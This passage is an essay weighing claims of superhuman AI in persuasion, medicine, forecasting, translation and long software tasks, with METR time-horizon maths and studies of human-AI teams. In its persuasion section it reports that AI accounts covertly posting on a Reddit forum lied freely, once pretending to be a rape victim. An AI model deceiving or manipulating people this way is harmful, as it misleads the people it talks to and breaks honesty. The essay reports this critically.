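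Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, dealt with motivation by paying people for success. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. They followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and paid human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude was also better at misleading people. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the answers right, compared with 62.4% when a person argued for the wrong answer and 55.1% when Claude did.

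Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about a point with each further question, to about 4 by the tenth. One likely reason is that people stopped trusting Claude after seeing through one of its false arguments. Overall, a second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people. The human persuaders were paid, but they were online workers with no particular talent for persuasion.

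As of mid-2025, the claim of superhuman persuasion was premature. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and people of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. But the results varied widely, and five of the twelve comparisons used one-off messages written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

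A much larger study had no human persuaders, so it couldn't show whether AI is more persuasive than people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence increased the average shift in people's views from 8.3 to 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, while tailoring the argument to the person never added more than one point. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

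### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against expert debaters and canvassers with strong incentives. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the political issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

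The table gives the average shift in views that each group produced, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in views | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
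| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. The best individual shifted views by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. The AI beat everyone tested, but experienced salespeople or politicians might do better.

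The experiments also included a version with equal speed. The AI normally answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models slow down and write short messages. Models don't follow instructions about length exactly, so the researchers set a new target ℓ each day:

$$\ell = \frac{E - pM}{1 - p}$$

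Here E is the intended average length, p is the share of conversations already finished, and M is the model's average length so far. If E were 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the new target would be (51 − 24)/0.6 = 45 words.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted very well how far people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

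So the AI won by saying more in the same time, and word for word it argued no better than a coached champion. This is still a superhuman ability in a text chat, but it may not carry over to spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words at once. The chat software also put people at a slight disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied.

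In another experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence. This shows that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions, but donating part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that information-heavy conversations, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

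Most of the effect wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

AI's advantage also seems to depend on already knowing what the other person wants. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 succeeded 94% of the time when told the person's preferences, compared with 54% for human persuaders. When the persuader had to find out those preferences, o3 succeeded 43% of the time and people 37%, which was not a significant difference.

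### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Such signs might be expected if every campaign can now use an AI that persuades better than a champion debater. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than the polls had predicted. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and 1.7% replied. Only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters texted.

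The election result is weak evidence, because many things affect elections and an advertisement isn't a conversation. The response rate is more informative, because in the experiments researchers paid people to read everything the AI wrote. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. By an estimate he cites, AI persuasion is cheaper than traditional campaigning, but not dramatically so, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter compared with $100, once the cost of reaching people is included.

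AI has been persuasive outside the laboratory when people were already paying attention. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) describes how researchers from Zurich secretly used AI to write comments on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts were more successful at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, in one case pretending to be a rape victim.

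Linch still rates AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's. His definition of persuasion includes building relationships, negotiating and shaping what large numbers of people think over a long time, none of which the experiments tested. His estimate relies on a general impression of AI's real-world effects, so he may be mistaking a lack of opportunity for a lack of skill.

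Altman's prediction has come true for text conversations with willing participants, where AI became more persuasive than professionals before it matched people at everything else. The "very strange outcomes" he said might follow have mostly not appeared, at least in politics.

### Medicine

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on several clinical reasoning tasks, such as listing possible diagnoses and deciding what to do next. On five written cases about treatment decisions, the model earned more than 85% of the available points, compared with 34% for doctors using their normal reference sources and 41% for doctors who could also use GPT-4. The model was no better than GPT-4 at estimating probabilities, such as the chance of disease after a positive test.

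Polished written cases are easier than real ones because somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. The researchers therefore also tested the model on the records of fewer than 80 patients from a Boston emergency department, as staff had written them. Using the information available when patients first arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, about two-thirds of the time. Two senior doctors reading the same records did so about half the time. This is good evidence that AI can beat an individual doctor at diagnosing from written notes. But the comparison included only two doctors, and in practice they would have seen the patient.

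Microsoft made a more dramatic claim in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) about MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the favoured diagnosis and one who watches the cost of tests. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to ask questions and order tests, which is much closer to real diagnosis than a multiple-choice exam. At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the cases, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%.

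However, the doctors weren't allowed to use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. They were generalists working on cases that the journal publishes because they are rare and baffling. In practice, a generalist would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. MAI-DxO had effectively been trained on the textbooks, so the comparison mostly shows that a generalist can't remember as much medicine as a language model. It is unknown how well doctors would have done with their normal aids. The cases also didn't include patients who were healthy or had minor conditions, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would order unnecessary tests for them.

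The models in both studies are several generations old, and newer ones are probably better. But a better model wouldn't fix Microsoft's comparison, because the problem was how the study treated the doctors.

### Forecasting

Forecasting should be an ideal test because nobody can have seen the answers in advance. But waiting for the outcomes is slow, so researchers often test AI on past events and try to hide the outcomes from it.

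The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in September 2024 that its GPT-4o-based forecasting bot was superhuman. On 177 past questions, the bot was right 87.7% of the time and the combined forecasts of users on the website Metaculus were right 87.0% of the time, a difference of about one question.

Critics soon pointed out that some outcomes had probably leaked. GPT-4o knew about some events after the date when its training data supposedly ended, and a web search restricted to old pages can still return pages that somebody has since updated. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, ran the bot on 324 newer questions. He measured its accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

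$$(p - o)^2$$

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.09, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The bot scored 0.195 and the Metaculus crowd 0.141, so the bot was clearly worse than the people it had supposedly beaten.

Two years later AI caught up in contests about events that hadn't happened yet. In September 2026 AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Luck matters in a single contest, so a separate comparison is more informative. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals were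 ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

This is a demanding baseline because combining the predictions of several good forecasters usually gives better results than using just one. AI matched this baseline but didn't beat it, so AI forecasting is now at the level of a small team of professionals and not yet superhuman by that standard.

### Translation and language understanding

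In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for human and machine translations.

This definition makes parity easier to reach with a smaller test. Suppose human translations are really 3 points better, and the uncertainty in the measured difference (its standard error) is 2 points. The difference is 1.5 times the uncertainty, which usually isn't significant, so the machine counts as having reached parity. With four times as many ratings, the uncertainty would fall to 1 point and the same machine would fall short of parity.

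The more serious problem was that the raters judged one sentence at a time. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) repeated the comparison with whole documents, and raters preferred the human translations more strongly. Raters who see only single sentences can't notice some mistakes, such as a translation calling the same company by two different names in successive sentences. Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and such sentences tend to be simpler and easier to translate back.

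Untrained raters can also miss errors that a professional would notice. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading systems while looking at the full document. The professionals clearly preferred human translations, and they ranked the systems quite differently from the online workers who had judged them earlier. The 2018 claim of parity therefore failed. Language models have become much better at translation since then, but a new parity claim would need professional raters who judge whole documents.

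A similar claim about understanding language rested on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests with tasks such as answering questions about a short passage. In January 2021 a Microsoft model made headlines by scoring 90.3, above the human score of 89.8. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that on most of the tests, people had answered only about 100 questions, while the AI systems answered all of them, more than 3,000 in one test.

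If people get 90% of 100 questions right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

or 3 points, so their true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Averaging eight tests of this size reduces the range to about 2 points either way, which is still four times Microsoft's lead. The people were also online workers with brief instructions, whereas the systems had trained on thousands of examples with the same quirks as the test. Some of the official answers were wrong too, and a system can learn to reproduce a consistent mistake that a careful person would avoid.

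The 2021 SuperGLUE result showed only that a system could beat a rough estimate of how well fairly casual workers could do on the test. The models of 2026 would very probably win a fair rerun.

### Which claims stand

| Claim | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human parity in translation (2018) | Failed when people judged whole documents |
| Superhuman language understanding (2021) | Premature, because the human scores were unreliable |
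| Superhuman forecasting (2024) | Failed on new questions, but AI drew level with a professional team in 2026 |
| Superhuman persuasion (predicted in 2023) | True of text conversations with willing strangers, mainly because of speed |
| Superhuman medical reasoning (2024) | True of diagnosis from written records, against a few individual doctors |
| Diagnosis four times as accurate as doctors' (2025) | Unproven, because the doctors lacked their usual aids |

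The failure of earlier claims is not enough reason to dismiss new ones. The Center for AI Safety was wrong about its forecasting bot, but within two years AI forecasting was much better than those who dismissed it as hype would have expected.

The two claims that stand are about tasks that take minutes and need only information already on the screen or in the AI's memory. None of the studies tested long-term work, such as a doctor following a patient for years and noticing when a treatment isn't working, or a campaign manager keeping a coalition together until election day.

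## Whether AI is still below human level at long tasks

The evidence only partly supports the usual reason for doubting that AI has reached human level, which is that it does worse than people on long projects. AI can now finish some software tasks that would take an expert a working week, but professionals still reject much of its work on shorter tasks that call for judgement.

### How errors add up

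Suppose a project has n steps, each depending on the ones before it, and a system gets each step right with probability r. If its errors are independent and any error ruins the project, it finishes with probability rⁿ. For 100 steps,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

If a single error makes a task fail, a system that errs once in 100 steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and one that errs once in 1,000 has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. On tasks between those lengths, the first system usually fails and the second usually succeeds. On a five-step task they would be hard to tell apart, succeeding 95% and 99.5% of the time.

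People make far more mistakes than one in 1,000, but they catch most of them. If a worker notices and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance of finishing becomes

$$\left(1 - (1-r)(1-c)\right)^n$$

Someone who gets one step in 20 wrong but catches 98% of those mistakes is left with one error per 1,000 steps, and finishes a 100-step task correctly 90% of the time. If they caught none of their mistakes, they would finish it correctly 0.6% of the time. Mistakes are easier to catch in some kinds of work than in others. A programmer whose code crashes knows at once that something is wrong, but a researcher who picks the wrong question in the first week may not find out for a year.

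### How METR measures a time horizon

To find a model's time horizon, METR pays experienced software, machine learning and security specialists to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. It then runs each AI several times on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve, as METR explains in a 2026 note on its modelling, is equivalent to

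$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With those values the curve predicts:

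| Time a person needs | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

This curve is much flatter than it would be if every hour of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. In that case, a system with a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task would have an 80% chance of completing a task of almost four hours, rather than 1.2. The curve is probably flatter because some short tasks are very hard for the model and some long ones are easy.

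When an AI model attempts the same task several times, it usually gets the same result each time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that an AI's attempts at a given task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas METR's type of curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Random slips would produce mixed results more often. A model that fails a task is often missing something the task needs, so trying again doesn't help.

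A horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the AI works on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. The task also has to be one connected piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

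### From five hours to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. The longest horizon it had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted that month that the longest measured horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and scored 12 hours. By early March, Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December on similar software tasks, if anyone could still measure it.

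Time horizons were already difficult to measure. No task in the suite took a person longer than 30 hours, and the best models failed few of them, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the minority of tasks that it had made public, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

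Kinniment and colleagues' 20 November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in fewer than six doublings, or about 20 months.

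The figure of a week is less certain than the older figures because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. When METR earlier checked its estimates against real attempts, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore easily take 10 or 160. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but the longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the best models' results.

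The models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR's staff had no use for any of the AI-designed evaluations, although the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to barely above it within a year. Presumably an evaluation can be competent without being one that METR would choose to run. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. That result is important because scoring an argument isn't a long task, so errors have little chance to accumulate.

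It may also be a little unfair to the models. Philosophy has no answer key, so the standard has to come from somebody's ratings, and a model with different but defensible standards would lose marks. METR (2026) also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Opus 5.5, alongside a low-budget version of a competition to speed up the training of a small language model. The competition can be scored by time. There are still only a few tasks that have to be scored against ratings, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

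### What the statistical re-analysis changes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption. In the simpler of their two models, the log odds of success are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where α is the AI's ability and f can be any smooth curve that never slopes downwards. METR's version is the special case in which f is a straight line. Fitted to METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, f is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A two-minute task and a half-hour task are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

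The new curves predict results on unseen tasks better than the old ones. They mostly change the estimates for older models, whose horizons are between two and 15 minutes, and the growth is still exponential. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons nearly match a rescaled version of α. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general skill at these tasks, even where the times it gives are misleading.

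Their warning about longer tasks matters more here. There is no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with length beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again between a week and a year, horizons could rise quickly without AI becoming much more capable. The trend could also stall while AI kept improving, if difficulty rises steeply over that range.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published nine days after METR's update, examined the human task times. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the successful times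 suggest. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could change as well, but this has not been tested.

All of this concerns software tasks with automatic scoring. For other tasks, how long a person takes may be a poor guide to whether AI can do them. Nguyen and Fithian mention earlier research in which human time predicted AI's success badly, both for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A chart of time horizons for such work would be of little use, since knowing that a task takes a person a day wouldn't help predict whether an AI could do it.

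### Messier work

METR designed its tasks to be clean, with full instructions and a program that checks the answer. METR also graded its original tasks for messiness, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model of that time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are long out of date, but companies have since published figures from their own work that show a similar gap.

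OpenAI reported in November that its agents do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs checking on training runs but failed 75% of the complex programming jobs on inference, meaning the software that runs a finished model. Unless the programming jobs were also far longer, the kind of work must explain such a large difference.

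In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long.

His figure for OpenAI is compatible with agents finishing nearly half of their three-hour tasks. If their success rate falls with task length as gradually as Opus 4.6's does, and is 46% at three hours, their 50% horizon is 2.3 hours and their 80% horizon is about 14 minutes. By this rough estimate, OpenAI's agents have an even chance of completing real work that takes a couple of hours, compared with METR tasks that take a working week.

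The gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, whereas METR chooses tasks with known solutions. An agent may also lack background that everyone in the office has, which would be a problem for a new employee too. Naam is right, though, that we can't forecast what AI will do in real jobs from METR's chart alone. The same figures from Anthropic would help, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

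In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Agents' measured performance also depends on how their work is graded. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. A code change can pass every automatic test and still be badly organised or duplicate existing code.

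### Duration, reliability or judgement

Length alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, at least for tasks of up to a working week. AI succeeds at tasks of that length about half the time when a computer can check the result, though these are also the tasks on which developers can most easily train models by trial and error. The Navier–Stokes run also lasted more than three days, but staff helped to steer it.

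Poor reliability explains part of the shortfall. An 80% horizon can be a tenth as long as the 50% one, and an employer who can't check the work will care about the shorter figure. But the failures cluster on particular tasks, which suggests that unreliability isn't the whole problem. If it were, the failures would be scattered at random and a few more attempts would fix most of them.

Weak judgement is the best-supported explanation for why AI models struggle with long tasks. The weakness shows up even on short tasks, such as scoring an argument, but it does more damage on longer projects because people rely on judgement to catch mistakes that tests don't reveal. Suppose a system makes an average of one error every 100 steps. If it gets good feedback and catches 90% of its errors, it will finish a 100-step project 90% of the time. If it gets no feedback and catches only 20%, it will finish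 the same project 45% of the time, which would look from the outside like an inability to do long tasks.

Whether this puts AI below human level depends on which humans it is compared with. The staff of METR and Epoch AI are specialists, and a typical adult couldn't design a useful evaluation of AI either. These results show that AI is still below professionals at open-ended work in their own fields, but not whether it is below the typical person, which is the bar for AGI. Ordinary adults manage projects that last for years, such as bringing up a child or keeping a small shop in business, but none of these tests covers anything like that.

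Even a one-year time horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't settle whether AI is still below human level at long tasks. Most of the tasks have checkable answers, and people also fail some of them, so a 50% success rate doesn't show that AI matches people. A better test would give people and AI the same projects, lasting from a day to several months, with the same documents and tools. The person who needed the work would decide whether to use it, without knowing whether a person or an AI had done it. Half of the projects would include regular feedback, and half would include none until the end.

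If AI fell behind people only on longer projects, even with feedback, the problem would be duration. The problem would be judgement if AI fell behind wherever feedback was missing, including on projects that took a day. Repeating each project a few times would show how much of the gap was bad luck. AI would have closed the gap once people accepted its work as often as human work on projects of every length, with no feedback along the way.

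Such a test would be slow because people would need six months to complete a six-month project. At the current rate, the time horizon METR measures for AI models would more than triple in that time. The human results would still be valid, however, and researchers could compare each new model with them.

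## Human partners and scaffolds that supply missing agency

An AI model that can't run a long project by itself can still be part of a group that does. Software can keep its notes and catch some of its mistakes, and a person can supply some of the judgement it lacks. But software helps much less with poor judgement than with forgetfulness, and in many experiments adding a person made the results worse.

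### How a scaffold works

On its own, a language model takes in some text and produces more text. A scaffold turns this into a long project by calling the model again and again with different instructions. A typical one works like this:

1. A person sets a goal, such as proving a conjecture or fixing a program.
2. The scaffold asks the model for a plan and splits it into smaller jobs.
3. For each job, the model writes commands, for example to search the web or run some code. The scaffold carries them out and shows the model the results. These are known as tool calls.
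4. The scaffold saves the useful results as notes, because a long project produces more text than the model can take in at once. Later calls begin by reading the notes.
5. A test, a proof checker or another copy of the model looks for mistakes.
6. If the check fails, the scaffold sends the job back with a report of what went wrong, or starts it again from scratch.
7. Where jobs don't depend on each other, many copies of the model work on them at the same time.

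Google's Cogentic is a scaffold for mathematics that runs on Gemini 4. According to *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, a coordinator divides each problem into several lines of attack and gives them to separate provers. One group of reviewers looks for errors in each draft, and another compares drafts from the same round to find shared blind spots. Both groups assume that every step is wrong and every citation is fake until they have strict proof otherwise.

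When the reviewers reject a draft, Cogentic saves any intermediate result that passes a second check in a permanent ledger, where it also records dead ends. The coordinator is not allowed to guess the answer, favour one approach or otherwise judge the mathematics, presumably because a bad judgement by the coordinator would mislead all the provers at once.

### Which weaknesses a scaffold can repair

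The notes make up for poor memory, the checks catch careless mistakes, and the parallel workers keep a project going when one approach gets stuck. If a project divides into parts that a computer can check, a scaffold can replace people almost entirely. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days in the summer of 2026 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. A newer model later did the same job in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math has also translated the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages and had never been fully understood by any one person. Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

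These are very long projects by human standards. But the published proofs supplied most of the plan, and the goal never changed.

A scaffold can't supply a skill that the model lacks, since repeating a step that always fails doesn't help. It is also less useful when the only available reviewer is another copy of the model. If each of three reviewers misses 30% of serious errors, and they do so independently, all three will miss a given error only 2.7% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). If they all miss the same errors, they will still miss 30% between them. Google DeepMind has reported a similar problem in one of its mathematics systems, whose review agents tended to approve proofs that looked the way they expected. They approved a flawed draft, and an outside mathematician found the gap.

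Choosing the goal is even harder to hand over. A scaffold can prompt the model to pick its own goal, but the choice will be only as good as the model's judgement, and there may be no way to check it for years. Drexler's collection of AI services has the same difficulty, since people still decide what the services are for.

### Testing whether people still add anything

Genewein and colleagues considered a "human obsolescence" test of whether people can still add anything. This test requires comparing the human-machine team with the machine alone, rather than with the person alone. A grandmaster who copies a chess program's moves will play far better than before, but the program would have done just as well without the grandmaster.

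Write M for the machine's performance alone and T for the performance of the machine together with people. People are obsolete at a task if

$$T \le M$$

for every sensible way of organising the team. The condition about organisation matters, because a bad team may only show that somebody divided up the work badly.

### Chess teams

Garry Kasparov played the first "advanced chess" match in 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov each had a computer to consult, and they drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

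In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament that people and computers could enter in any combination. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov attributes their win to their skill at directing the machines to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players with machines and a good process could beat strong players with machines and a worse process.

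Computers were already superhuman at chess in 2005, when Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the best players in the world, 5.5–0.5. But people weren't obsolete at it then, which shows that a machine can be better than any person and still benefit from a person's help.

The benefit didn't last. As Gwern noted, by about 2007 teams were losing more and more games because of human mistakes. In a freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing without human help came first and the best human-computer team came third. One tournament is weak evidence, but programs have improved a lot since then. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly every game now ends in a draw, which leaves a person hardly any room to improve on the program. People therefore stopped adding anything to the programs' play about twenty years after Deep Blue's victory.

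### When adding a person makes things worse

Outside chess, combining people with AI has usually produced disappointing results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, but 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone.

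The result depended mainly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team beat people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the team did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Working together hurt performance on decisions, such as diagnosing a disease, and seemed to help a little on creative work, such as writing, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative work.

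Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, people had to recognise types of bird, and in the other they had to spot fake hotel reviews:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The following estimates assume that the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, and that the team was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Exactly one of them was right on about 36% of the birds, and the teams picked the right one in 86% of those cases. For the hotel reviews, exactly one was right about 48% of the time, and the teams picked correctly in only 60% of those cases. Siding with the AI every time would have been right in 69% of them. People who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it often overrule the AI when it is right.

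This is bad news for human partners, because AI is overtaking people at more tasks. But in most of these experiments, a person looked at the AI's answer and made the final decision. Very few experiments gave the person and the AI the parts of the job each did best, as the winning chess amateurs had done. The AI systems tested were also much weaker than those of 2026.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), the field experiment that gave the frontier its name, shows that even professionals can't always tell when to trust AI. In the experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work, some with access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Those who had scored below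 average beforehand gained the most.

The researchers also designed a task just outside GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. About 84% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. The consultants who had taken a short training session on using GPT-4 did worst.

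The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it can't show whether the consultants were still needed for the first set of tasks. It does show that human partners can fail to supply their judgement. Most of the consultants could have solved the brand problem themselves, but some stopped doing the thinking that the task still required of them when they used GPT-4.

### The Riemann hypothesis

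The most impressive partnership so far produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics expressed "full confidence" in it. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check of all 175,187 files and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it finished without errors.

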